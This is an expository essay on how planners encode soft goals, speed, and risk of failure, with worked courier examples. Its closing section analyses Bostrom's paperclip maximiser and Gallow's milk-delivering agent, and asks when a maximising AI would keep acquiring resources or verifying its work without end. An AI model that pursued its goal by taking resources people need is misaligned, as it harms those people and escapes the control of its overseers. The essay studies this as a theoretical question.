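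Katz and colleagues also propose an encoding without markers, in which the primary cost of an action is the utility that it loses. Handing over a parcel costs −1, and taking it back would cost 1. For a plan that passes through the states $s_0, \ldots, s_n$, the intermediate utilities cancel out:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(u(s_{i-1}) - u(s_i)\bigr) = u(s_0) - u(s_n).$$

The total cost depends only on the utilities of the first and last states. Plan 2 has a total cost of −8, and the lowest-cost plan within the budget is the one with the highest final utility. This encoding adds no fluents or actions, but it needs a planner that can handle negative costs. Each action must also specify the previous value of any utility-bearing feature it changes, because otherwise its cost would depend on the state.

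These encodings were meant to let planners use heuristics from ordinary planning on over-subscription problems. Katz and colleagues tested this on problems from past competitions, with budgets of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the best known cost of achieving all the goals. Blind search, which always assumes that the maximum utility is still reachable, solved more problems than the best of the heuristics at every budget. It solved 1,190 problems against 1,139 at the 25 per cent budget, and 651 against 624 at the 100 per cent budget.

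Heuristics that ignore the budget are often too optimistic to help. Katz and Keyder (2022), in *A∗ Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning*, give the example of an agent that can move to one location and from there to another. Each move costs 1, and each location is worth 10. A heuristic that ignores the budget estimates that the agent will forgo no value, but the agent must forgo 10 if the budget is 1 and 20 if it is 0. Katz and Keyder built heuristics that account for the remaining budget, and they report that searches using them are competitive with the best earlier heuristic methods and often better.

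A budget can also shrink after planning. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, consider plans that operators have already checked, such as a sequence of commands for a spacecraft. If a plan now exceeds the budget, the planner may delete actions but may not add or reorder any. In one example, an action costs 10 and achieves a goal worth 1. A second action costs 5 and achieves a goal worth 2, but it only works after the first. With a budget of 10, the best remaining plan is the first action alone, although the second action costs less and achieves a more valuable goal.

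Del Toro and colleagues prove that deciding whether a reduced plan can reach a given utility is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. Each number becomes an action whose cost and utility both equal that number, and the budget and required utility are both set to the target. A reduced plan can then succeed only if the costs of its actions add up to exactly the target.

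They tried two encodings to solve the reduction problem. One is an over-subscription problem in which the planner either applies or skips each action in turn. The other is an integer linear program, which represents the same choices as 0–1 variables subject to linear constraints. The integer programs did better in their tests.

### The price of closing a fridge

With soft goals, somebody has to decide how much each goal is worth. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) describe a household robot that has to take a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on the table. Two classical planners found seven-step plans that left the fridge open, because the goal did not mention the fridge. A language model proposed an eight-step plan that also closed it. Bachner and Gamliel suggest making "the fridge is closed"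 a soft goal with a "small reward", and report that classical planners then chose the eight-step plan.

They give no figure for the reward or for the cost of a step, but the compiled costs show how large the reward has to be. Let each step cost $c$ and let a closed fridge be worth $r$. The seven-step plan costs $7c + r$, because it forgoes the reward, and the eight-step plan costs $8c$. The planner therefore prefers to close the fridge only if

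$$r > c.$$

If each step costs 1, the best plan leaves the fridge open when the reward for closing it is 0.5 and closes it when the reward is 1.5. At a reward of 1, the two options tie. If steps cost nothing, any positive reward is enough to justify closing it. Bachner and Gamliel also state that the length of the plan stayed within 5 per cent of the original, but going from seven steps to eight is an increase of about 14 per cent.

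A very large reward would be harmless in this example because serving the beer is compulsory, but it could do harm if serving were a soft goal too. Suppose serving is worth 10, a closed fridge is worth 5 and each step costs 1. If the fridge starts closed and its broken door can't be closed again once opened, serving the beer takes seven steps and scores 10 − 7 = 3. Doing nothing scores 5, so the best plan is to leave the beer in the fridge.

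Bachner and Gamliel instead make closing the fridge compulsory once the robot has taken a beer and no longer needs the fridge. This avoids having to set a penalty for leaving it open, but if the door were broken, no plan for serving the beer would be valid.

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) assigns no values to goals, because it assumes that users' preferences are hard to elicit and do not fit a utility function. It keeps the budget and the soft goals, but works out how the goals depend on each other instead of choosing between them. A courier company might learn, for example, that no plan can deliver both parcel 1 and parcel 10 within 60 minutes, and then decide which customer has to wait.

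## Encoding "as quickly as possible" (2003–2023)

"Deliver as many parcels as possible, as quickly as possible" is ambiguous about how the number of parcels and the time taken relate. It may mean that parcels come first and time only decides between plans that deliver the same number, which is called a lexicographic order. Or it may mean that giving up some parcels for speed is acceptable, so a fast plan that delivers eight can beat a slow one that delivers ten.

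The courier robot can do nothing or follow one of three plans: four parcels in 20 minutes (plan 1), eight in 60 (plan 2) or ten in 120 (plan 3). The lexicographic order selects plan 3. Time would matter only if another plan also delivered ten parcels. If the company is willing to trade parcels for speed, any of the four options can be best, depending on how many parcels a minute is worth.

A planner can follow a lexicographic order without combining the two quantities. It first finds the largest number of parcels that any plan can deliver, turns that number into a threshold goal, and then looks for the fastest plan that meets it. But this takes two searches, and many planners accept only a single objective.

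### A price for each minute

The simplest way to trade parcels for speed is to subtract a cost $c$ for each minute:

$$\text{parcels} - c \times \text{minutes}.$$

This is the net benefit calculated earlier at $c = 0.05$, with each parcel worth 1. The table adds three other prices.

| Plan | $c = 0.02$ | $c = 0.05$ | $c = 0.15$ | $c = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan 1 | 3.6 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
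| Plan 2 | 6.8 | 5 | −1 | −7 |
| Plan 3 | 7.6 | 4 | −8 | −20 |

Plan 3 delivers two more parcels than plan 2 but takes 60 minutes longer, so it is better as long as $2 > 60c$. Plan 2 becomes the best choice once $c$ exceeds $1/30$. By the same comparison, plan 1 becomes best above $c = 1/10$ and doing nothing becomes best above $c = 1/5$.

These trade-offs are easier to judge as minutes per extra parcel. Plan 3 is best for a company that would let the robot spend more than 30 minutes on one extra parcel. Plan 2 is best if the limit is between 10 and 30 minutes, and plan 1 if it is between 5 and 10 minutes. Below 5 minutes, the robot should stay at the depot.

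Many planners count each action as 1, whatever its duration. This minimises the number of actions rather than the time taken. One 30-minute drive then counts as quicker than three 5-minute drives.

### Discounting

The other common encoding multiplies the number of parcels by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every minute the plan takes:

$$\text{parcels} \times \gamma^{\text{minutes}}.$$

| Plan | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.97$ |
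|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan 1 | 3.92 | 3.27 | 2.18 |
| Plan 2 | 7.53 | 4.38 | 1.29 |
| Plan 3 | 8.87 | 2.99 | 0.26 |

Plans 2 and 3 tie when $10\gamma^{120} = 8\gamma^{60}$, which means $\gamma^{60} = 0.8$ and $\gamma \approx 0.9963$. Plans 1 and 2 tie when $\gamma^{40} = 0.5$, which means $\gamma \approx 0.9828$. Doing nothing is never the best plan, because it scores 0 and plan 1 scores above 0 for any positive $\gamma$.

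Taking logarithms shows how this differs from a price per minute. Ranking plans by the discounted score is the same as ranking them by

$$\ln(\text{parcels}) - \text{minutes} \times \ln(1/\gamma).$$

So discounting also subtracts a fixed penalty for each minute, but from the logarithm of the number of parcels. Doubling the number of parcels therefore always justifies the same delay, about 69 minutes at $\gamma = 0.99$, whether the number goes from 4 to 8 or from 40 to 80. If the penalty is instead subtracted from the number of parcels itself, 40 extra parcels justify ten times the delay that 4 do.

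Changes that look harmless can alter the discounted ranking. Suppose the company adds a bonus of 10 points for any plan that sends the robot out. With a fixed penalty per minute, the bonus does not affect the choice among plans 1, 2 and 3. With discounting, plans 2 and 3 start from 18 and 20 points instead of 8 and 10, and the discount factor at which they tie rises from 0.9963 to about 0.9982.

The score also depends on when each parcel is credited. The table credits all parcels at the end of the plan. If each parcel counts when the customer receives it, and the deliveries are evenly spaced, plans 2 and 3 tie at about 0.992. Plan 3 scores higher than in the table because its slow last parcels no longer reduce the value of the earlier ones. Haddawy and Hanks's deadline utilities, which give each moment its own weight, also count deliveries as they happen.

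### A plan that no price selects

Now add a plan 4, which delivers five parcels in 40 minutes. No other plan delivers at least as many parcels in at most the same time: plan 1 is faster but delivers fewer, while plans 2 and 3 deliver more but take longer. Even so, no value of $c$ makes plan 4 the best. To beat plan 1, it needs

$$5 - 40c > 4 - 20c, \quad \text{so } c < 0.05.$$

To beat plan 2, it needs

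$$5 - 40c > 8 - 60c, \quad \text{so } c > 0.15.$$

The two claims cannot both be true, because on a graph of parcels against minutes, the straight line from plan 1 to plan 2 passes through six parcels at 40 minutes, and plan 4 lies below it. A penalty per minute can only select plans on the upper edge of the convex hull, the figure that such lines enclose.

Tossing a coin between plans 1 and 2 also gives an average of six parcels in 40 minutes. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) uses this idea for plans that can fail, and shows that mixing plans at random can achieve every point of the convex hull on average. But on any single day the robot follows only one of the two plans, and neither delivers six parcels in 40 minutes. If the robot has to be back within 40 minutes and the company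 needs five deliveries, neither plan meets both requirements.

Plan 4 is not chosen at any discount factor either. To be chosen at some discount factor, it would have to deliver more than about 5.7 parcels in 40 minutes. If it delivered six, it would be chosen for $\gamma$ between about 0.980 and 0.986, whereas with a fixed penalty per minute it could at best tie, at $c = 1/10$.

A threshold goal does select plan 4. If the planner minimises time subject to "at least 5 delivered", plan 4 wins with 40 minutes against 60 and 120. Maximising parcels within a 40-minute budget gives the same answer. Whether this is an advantage depends on what the company wants. If every minute really costs it the same amount and every parcel brings in the same amount, plan 4 is never its best option, and the price correctly excludes it. The price fails only when the company's preference takes another form, such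 as a firm minimum.

### How large a weight must be

A designer who wants parcels to have strict priority can try to get it from a single number by giving them a large weight $W$:

$$W \times \text{parcels} - \text{minutes}.$$

Suppose one plan delivers more parcels than another. It must score higher however long it takes, so $W$ times the difference in parcels has to exceed the difference in minutes. If $\delta$ is the smallest difference in degree that can occur between two plans and $T$ is the largest difference in time, it is enough that

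$$W > \frac{T}{\delta}.$$

For the courier, $\delta$ is one parcel and $T$ is 120 minutes, so any weight above 120 is enough. For the original four options, any weight above 30 is enough, because no extra parcel adds more than 30 minutes. This threshold matches the earlier switch at $c = 1/30$, since the weight is $1/c$.

The weight is safe only while $T$ is known. Suppose the designer sets $W = 121$ and roadworks then stretch plan 3 to 400 minutes. Plan 3 now scores 1,210 − 400 = 810 and plan 2 scores 968 − 60 = 908, so the planner chooses plan 2 and leaves two parcels undelivered, even though deliveries were supposed to take priority over speed. If nothing limits how long a plan can take, the same can happen with any weight.

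For whole parcels there is a remedy, which is to compress time into a range smaller than one parcel. Gerevini and Long's term $1 - 1/\text{time}$ attempts this but breaks down for plans shorter than one unit of time. With $t$ for the time, the objective

$$\text{parcels} - \frac{t}{1+t}$$

has no such gap. The fraction is 0 for a plan that takes no time, rises with $t$ and never reaches 1, so ten parcels always score more than 9 and nine parcels never do.

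This remedy needs a smallest step between degrees, and a quantity such as tons of rock has none. Suppose one plan hauls 8 tons in 60 minutes and another hauls 8.001 tons in 120. The heavier load ranks first only if $W$ exceeds 60,000 per ton, or 60 million if the loads differ by a single gram. However large the designer makes $W$, the extra hour will outweigh a small enough difference in load. Compressing time does not help either, because the extra hour still changes the fraction by about 0.008, which outweighs the 0.001-ton difference.

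### An order that no number can express

No other formula would fix the failure with tons, because no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order on two real quantities, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954.

To see why, suppose some function did give every combination of tonnage and time a score that respects the order. For each possible tonnage, there is a plan that hauls it in 60 minutes and another that takes 120. The faster plan must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores, and every such gap contains a fraction. Gaps for different tonnages cannot overlap, because even the slow plan for the larger load must score above the fast plan for the smaller one. Each tonnage would therefore have its own fraction. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that any interval contains too many real numbers for each to have its own fraction, so no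 such function exists.

The argument needs a continuous range of tonnages but only two different times. In a problem with finitely many plans, a large enough weight always exists, but it may be too large for a computer to score plans accurately. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits. With a weight of $10^{17}$, a plan that delivers eight parcels in 30 minutes gets the same score as one that takes 60 minutes, because rounding removes the difference in minutes.

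A planner that compares two numbers in turn avoids both problems. But if it strictly puts tons first, it will choose a plan that takes an hour longer to haul one more gram, which users may not want. Rounding loads to the nearest tenth of a ton would prevent this in most cases, but not when the extra gram changes the rounded value.

### Routes that can fail

Uncertainty adds a continuous quantity, the probability of success, to problems that otherwise have none. *Probabilistic Reasoning about Actions in Nonmonotonic Causal Theories* (Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, 2003) defines plans "of goodness $g$" using only this quantity. In its example, a robot has to fetch one of two objects from location b and bring it to location c. The move to b succeeds with probability 0.95 and the move to c with probability 0.9, so the plan has goodness 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

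If the robot needs one particular object, the same plan has goodness 0. The model gives no probabilities for which object the robot picks up, so it might always pick the wrong one, and goodness counts only success that does not depend on which object it picks up. Making the trip twice brings both objects and raises the goodness to 0.855², or about 0.731. The second trip carries no penalty because Eiter and Lukasiewicz leave action costs out of the model.

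Suppose the courier has one urgent parcel and two routes. The safe route takes 60 minutes and always succeeds. The fast route takes 10 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time; otherwise the robot gets stuck in a flooded underpass and never arrives. The safe route has goodness 1 and the fast route 0.9. If the required goodness is 0.9, both routes qualify, and the threshold alone gives the planner no reason to choose the faster one.

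Discounting does weigh the 50 minutes against the risk. If arriving is worth 1, the safe route has an expected value of $\gamma^{60}$ and the fast route $0.9\gamma^{10}$. These are equal when $\gamma^{50} = 0.9$, at $\gamma \approx 0.9979$. The planner takes the safe route if $\gamma$ is above this value and the fast one if it is below.

One way to understand the figure is to imagine that the customer may cancel the order with probability $1 - \gamma$ in each minute. Then $\gamma^t$ is the chance that the order still stands after $t$ minutes. With $\gamma = 0.9979$, the extra 50 minutes on the safe route carry a 10 per cent risk of cancellation, which matches the risk of getting stuck on the fast route.

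A discounted reward for reaching the goal can make a planner prefer a fast plan to a reliable one. *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020), a paper on how robots can explain their plans, has two theorems that imply otherwise. It gives reward 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and defines a "plausible" plan as one that reaches the goal with certainty. According to the theorems, the best plausible plan maximises the discounted reward and takes the fewest steps. The courier's routes are a counterexample to the first claim. If each minute is a step, the safe route is the only plausible plan, but the fast route has the higher discounted reward when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 0.9979. The reasoning does hold if all actions are deterministic, because a plan of $n$ steps then has a discounted reward of $\gamma^n$, which is highest for the shortest plan. The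 paper's own system uses deterministic actions, so the error may do little harm there.

### A price for failure

The flooded underpass is a dead end, a state from which no course of action can reach the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also defines dead ends relative to a policy, a rule that fixes the action for each state. A state is a dead end for a policy if following that policy from there cannot reach the goal. A courier whose policy is to circle the same block forever is in a dead end for that policy, even if turning left would bring it to the house.

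The stochastic shortest path problem, the standard model of planning for speed under uncertainty, is to find the policy with the lowest expected time to the goal. The model assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state, which is false when there are dead ends. A robot in a dead end never arrives, so a fast route that might lead into one has an infinite expected time. If every route carries some risk of this, they all have infinite expected times and the planner cannot rank them.

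*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) sets out what a planner should do instead, depending on the cost of failure. If the agent can avoid all dead ends from its starting state, the standard criterion still works, but some of the usual algorithms need changes because they would try to compute the dead ends' infinite costs.

Other failures are unavoidable but cause only a finite loss. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone with a ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap connecting flight might not. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice. In such cases the planner adds a penalty $D$ for ending in a dead end.

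The courier's safe route takes 60 minutes. The fast route takes 10 minutes but fails one time in ten, so if a failure adds a penalty of $D$ minutes, its expected total is $10 + 0.1D$. The two routes are equal at $D = 500$. The earlier formula $T/\delta$ gives the same result, since the routes differ by 50 minutes and by 0.1 in probability, and $50/0.1 = 500$. If $D$ instead stands for the whole failed trip, including the 10 minutes, the figure is 510.

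A fixed penalty $D$ for dead ends can make a state with some chance of success look worse than a dead end. Suppose $D$ is 100, and the only available action in some state costs 10.1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, otherwise leading to a dead end. The state's expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, which is more than the dead end's 100. Raising the penalty does not help, because Kolobov and colleagues show that the same problem can arise for any $D$ if the action's cost is set in proportion to $D + 1$. They therefore let the agent give up in any state at cost $D$, which limits the cost of every state to $D$. Giving up works like an ordinary action that leads to the goal, so standard algorithms apply again.

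This option gives the courier a third choice. If the penalty is below about 11 minutes, accepting it at once is better than trying the fast route, so the robot stays at the depot. Between 11 and 500 minutes it takes the fast route, and above 500 it takes the safe one.

A low penalty can also make failure attractive. Roche and colleagues describe a safe plan that costs 20 and always succeeds, and a risky plan that succeeds with probability 0.4. When the risky plan succeeds it costs 25, so it is both less reliable and slower. When it fails, it does so after a cost of only 5. With a penalty of 10, its expected cost is

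$$0.4 \times 25 + 0.6 \times (5 + 10) = 19,$$

and the planner prefers it. The early failures bring down the average. In this example, the safe plan wins once the penalty exceeds about 11.7.

Programs that learn by trial and error face the same problem. Pereira and de Barros (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, note that learning without a discount may never settle on stable values when there are dead ends, and that discounting can make the program pursue the goal poorly. They propose two learning algorithms, one with a finite penalty and one with two criteria, and report that both reached goals reliably and at low cost in grid and planning benchmarks.

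### Success first, then speed

For some failures, no finite penalty seems right. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death. For such cases they propose a lexicographic order, in which the planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then minimises the expected cost of the successful runs among the policies that tie. The courier takes the safe route under this rule, however long it is.

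Kolobov and colleagues state a theorem that, for each problem, the two criteria have the same best policies if the finite penalty is above some threshold. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but found it easy to guess in practice. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 always produced a policy that was best under both criteria. Using the penalty was also at least ten times faster than solving for the lexicographic order directly.

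The theorem is right about the probability of success, but it can fail for policies that tie on that probability. Suppose the courier robot has only two roads to the house and succeeds with probability 0.9 on either. Road A reaches a ford after 5 minutes, where the robot may get stuck, and the house is another 25 minutes past the ford. Road B takes 29 minutes, and the robot may get stuck at the very end.

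| Road | Time if the robot arrives | Average time over all trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 + 0.9 × 25 = 27.5 |
| B | 29 | 29 |

If only successful trips count, road B is better. With a penalty, $0.1D$ is added to the average time of both roads, so road A is better however large the penalty is. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) prove a more careful version of the theorem, which covers ties only between policies certain to succeed.

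Trevizan and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, chose the criterion that favours road A. They still maximise the probability of success first, but then minimise the expected cost over all runs, including those that end in a dead end. This suits a company that pays for the robot's time whether or not the parcel arrives, while counting only successful runs suits a customer who wants to know how long a parcel takes if it arrives.

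Freire and Delgado object to giving probability of success strict priority over cost. Suppose somebody wants to cross a river that has a waterfall downstream. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream is perfectly safe, but walking part of the way and then swimming can be almost as safe. Under the lexicographic rule, the person always walks to the bridge. Freire and Delgado prove that for any gain in probability, however small, and any increase in cost, however large, there is a problem in which following the rule means accepting that increase for that gain or a smaller one.

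They also show that penalties and discounts have the opposite weakness. In any given problem, a large enough penalty makes the planner choose the more reliable of two policies. Their proof gives a sufficient penalty, the cost of the more reliable policy divided by the difference in probability of success. For the courier this is 60/0.1 = 600, more than the 500 needed. But no single penalty works for all problems. With a penalty of 600, the planner chooses the 60-minute safe route. If the safe route took 80 minutes, the planner would choose the fast one, which totals 10 + 60 = 70. No single discount factor works for all problems either, however close to 1. This is the same difficulty as with large weights, because differences in probability can be arbitrarily small.

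### A reward that does not fade

Freire and Delgado's own proposal is GUBS, short for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". It scores each run of a policy by

$$U = u(C) + K \quad \text{if the run reaches the goal, and} \quad U = u(C) \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of the run, $u$ is a function that falls as the cost rises but stays between two fixed limits, and $K$ is a constant reward for reaching the goal. The planner maximises the expected value of $U$. If $K$ is larger than the gap between these limits, every successful run scores higher than every failed run. This holds in all problems because neither $K$ nor the limits depend on how long plans can take.

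The priority applies to single runs, not to policies, so a planner may still accept a little more risk to save a lot of time. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019) point out in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* that GUBS implies neither the maximum probability of success nor the lexicographic rule.

For the courier, let $u(C) = e^{-0.01C}$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the minutes pass. A robot that gets stuck goes on using up time, so its $u$ is 0. The expected scores are

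$$\text{safe: } e^{-0.6} + K \approx 0.549 + K, \qquad \text{fast: } 0.9\,(e^{-0.1} + K) \approx 0.814 + 0.9K.$$

The fast and safe routes tie at $K \approx 2.66$. The planner takes the fast route with $K = 2$ and the safe one with $K = 3$. If $K$ were 0, the scores would match those from discounting at about 0.99 per minute. GUBS thus combines a discounted reward with one that does not shrink over time.

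Freire and Delgado also give a limit on how much reliability the planner will give up. Suppose the limits of $u$ are 0 and 1, and one policy succeeds with probability $P$ and another with a lower probability $P'$. Then the planner can prefer the less reliable policy only if

$$\frac{P'}{P} > \frac{K}{1+K}.$$

For the courier's routes the ratio is 0.9, so any $K$ of 9 or more rules out the fast route, no matter how long the safe one takes. If one policy succeeds with probability 0.89 and another with probability 0.9, $K$ must be at least 89 to rule out the first. With $K$, unlike with a penalty in minutes, the designer can decide what proportion of the best possible reliability the planner may give up before knowing the problem.

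The limit is conservative, as Freire and Delgado's experiment shows. They modelled the river as a grid of 5 by 100 squares, where crossing by the bridge takes 201 steps and always succeeds. With $K = 1$, they could guarantee only that the best policy would succeed at least half the time, but it succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at all three strengths of current they tried. In the strongest current, however, GUBS gave a lower probability of success than penalties and discounting for the same expected cost. A function $u$ that falls more slowly reduced the difference.

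Another drawback is that the best action depends on how much time has already passed. With $K = 2$, the courier takes the fast route if it is just setting out. If it has already lost 30 minutes, it takes the safe route, which scores 2.407 against 2.403 for the fast one. Because $u$ flattens out, another 50 minutes matter less when the courier is already late, while the reward for arriving is unchanged. The planner therefore has to include elapsed time in the state.

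*GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) developed the approach as a way to make arbitrary trade-offs between cost and the probability of success. Crispino's thesis, *Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm* (2023), compared a heuristic search for GUBS problems with a simpler method based on value iteration, which repeatedly updates the values of states. The search could do better with a good heuristic or on very large problems, and the simpler method could do better otherwise.

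### Choosing the success rate directly

A user of GUBS still has to express a wish such as "succeed at least 95 per cent of the time" through the constant $K$. Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026), in *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, derived a formula for a reward sufficient to guarantee a requested probability of success. Freire and Delgado's limit already provides one such value. If some policy is certain to succeed, $K = 19$ is enough for 95 per cent, because 19/20 is 0.95. The river experiment suggests that a value chosen this way may make the planner more cautious than the user asked for.

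In their other paper of 2026, on minimising conditional cost, Roche and colleagues drop the reward and let the user state the minimum directly. The planner minimises the expected cost of the successful runs, subject to a probability of success of at least $p$. For the courier, $p = 0.9$ gives the fast route and $p = 1$ the safe one. At $p = 0.95$ the best policy is to toss a coin before setting out and take each route half the time. The robot then succeeds in 95 per cent of trips, and the successful ones take

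$$\frac{0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10}{0.95} \approx 36 \text{ minutes}$$

on average. Roche and colleagues prove that, if costs are whole numbers and the total is limited, a random choice between at most two policies is always enough. The guarantee then applies to the average over many trips. A customer whose coin falls the wrong way gets a 90 per cent chance.

They tested the method on 16 problems, in which a car crosses a road network with few spare tyres or a swimmer crosses Freire and Delgado's river. Compared with the lexicographic rule, it reduced the average cost of successful runs by 10 to 23 per cent in the tyre problems and by 23 to 50 per cent in the river problems. These figures are averages over 20 minimum probabilities, some of them very low, so much of the reduction comes from accepting more failures, which the lexicographic rule never does. A fairer comparison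 is with a planner that had the same minimum but used a penalty. In one tyre problem, both methods succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and the successful runs cost 28.4 with the new method and 39.8 with the penalty.

Roche and colleagues argue that the time a drone spends in the air before it crashes contributes nothing to putting out a fire, so only successful flights should count. But ignoring the time spent on failed runs creates an incentive to fail. Suppose the courier always arrives, after 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and after 120 minutes when there is a traffic jam, for an average of 39 minutes. If the company asks for a success rate of 90 per cent and the courier can abandon a delivery, the best policy is to give up whenever there is a jam. This lowers the average for successful deliveries to 30 minutes, but the customers who would have waited longest get nothing.

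## Whether a maximiser ever has reason to stop (2012–2026)

The planning models described so far assume that a robot can detect without error that it has delivered its last parcel. Real sensors and memory can be wrong, so a planner that allows for error may never reach certainty that it has finished. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) used this kind of doubt to argue that even a modest goal could lead a very capable AI system to acquire resources without end.

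### Paperclips, with and without a limit

The argument combines two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

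One of Bostrom's examples is a system whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. A factory owner stops when the next paperclip costs more than it sells for. This system values only paperclips, so it has no reason to skip making one unless making it would mean fewer paperclips overall, and it has a use for almost any matter or energy it can reach. Bostrom expects expansion to take fewer resources as technology improves. Once the system can build spacecraft that copy themselves, a single launch could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe.

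Discounting would not end the expansion. Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings back 100 units after 50 years. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, the 100 units are worth about 7.7 at launch, so the system sends the probe. For the same probe launched a million years from now, discounting shrinks the resources spent and the return in the same proportion, so the launch is still worthwhile. A factor of 0.9 would reduce the return to about 0.5 at launch, which would rule out every such probe, including the first.

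A system may have reason to keep going even when its goal is a fixed number. Bostrom considers a system that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to test repeatedly whether there are 32 and whether they meet the specifications. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the same point about exactly one million paperclips. The system may always assign some probability to having false memories of making them.

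"Exactly 32 paperclips" is a Boolean goal, so by Haddawy and Hanks's result on two-valued utility, a system acting under uncertainty maximises its probability of success. The target number of paperclips is fixed, but the system can keep trying to raise that probability.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the system has made its paperclips and there is a 0.1 chance of a mistake. Each check has an even chance of catching any remaining mistake, which the system then corrects, so each check halves the chance that a mistake remains. If each check also reduces a plan's value by 0.001 of the value of the goal, plans with different numbers of checks compare as follows.

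| Checks | Chance of a remaining mistake | Gain from the last check | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | 0.90000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.94900 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.97300 |
| 5 | 0.00313 | 0.00313 | 0.99188 |
| 6 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 | 0.99244 |
| 7 | 0.00078 | 0.00078 | 0.99222 |

The sixth check gains more than 0.001 and the seventh gains less, so the system should make six. In general, check number $n$ is worth making as long as

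$$\frac{0.1}{2^n} > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a check. Even very cheap checks soon stop being worthwhile. At a thousandth of the original cost, the system makes 16 checks instead of six. If checks are free, however, every check improves the score, so there is no best plan, just as there was none for the courier who could always wait for another parcel.

Bostrom says that the testing continues only if it has no relevant drawback and no other action has a higher expected utility. A second aim of even slight importance could therefore end it. But a drawback counts only if it is part of the system's own objective. If the objective does not include electricity or land, using them gives the system no reason to stop, however much people need them.

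The halving also assumes that the checks fail independently. If the system looks at the paperclips ten times through the same faulty camera, the later looks may reveal nothing new. It then has no reason to repeat the check, but it may have a reason to build a better camera, so trying to become more certain could lead it to seek more resources.

A check also has to be able to change what the system does. Bostrom notes that, in the standard model, information that will never affect a decision has no value. Suppose the system has run out of wire and cannot replace a bad paperclip. A check passes with probability 0.95, which raises its confidence to about 0.947, and fails with probability 0.05, which lowers its confidence to 0. The average is

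$$0.95 \times 0.947 + 0.05 \times 0 \approx 0.9,$$

the same as before the check. The system knows more but is no more likely to succeed. Endless checking therefore requires that a mistake can still be put right, which Bostrom's example allows for.

### Milk as soon as possible

A deadline or a reward for speed might remove an agent's incentive to gather resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It would be irrational for the agent to improve its own intelligence or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

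Gallow draws a wider distinction between what is valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An argument that resources are useful therefore does not show that an agent will seek them. He also proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each of them. When he assumes that an agent's desires are random, he finds general tendencies to leave less to chance, preserve current desires and keep more choices open later, but none to acquire resources.

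The milk example covers what the agent does before the delivery. Afterwards, the agent could still use all the resources it can get to verify that the milk arrived. It has reason to check only if late milk is still worth something, since it could then return to the shop if it found the fridge empty.

How long checks remain useful depends on how the designer has encoded "as soon as possible". Suppose milk that arrives after $t$ minutes is worth $0.99^t$. The agent delivers it at minute 10 with a 0.1 chance of a mistake, and a check followed by a second trip would bring the milk at minute 21. The first check is then worth 0.05 × 0.81, or about 0.04. A year-long project to build better instruments would gain less than $10^{-2000}$, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a standard 64-bit number. An exact maximiser with nothing else to do would still start the project because the gain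 is positive, but even a tiny drawback would outweigh that gain.

If the designer instead subtracts a fixed amount for every minute without milk, and sets no horizon, the incentive to keep checking does not fade. A minute without milk next year lowers the score as much as one today, so finding the mistake next year still prevents all the later losses. Under either encoding, the agent in Gallow's example therefore has no reason to delay the delivery. But the example determines what the agent does afterwards only if late milk is worthless or further checks are penalised.

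### A fixed window and a yearly quota

If the goal is "Deliver the milk within the next ten minutes", late milk is worthless. After ten minutes the agent cannot repair a failure, so checking then has no value. The window also limits what the agent can gain by preparing, because ten minutes leaves little time to build anything. A ten-year window would leave plenty of time.

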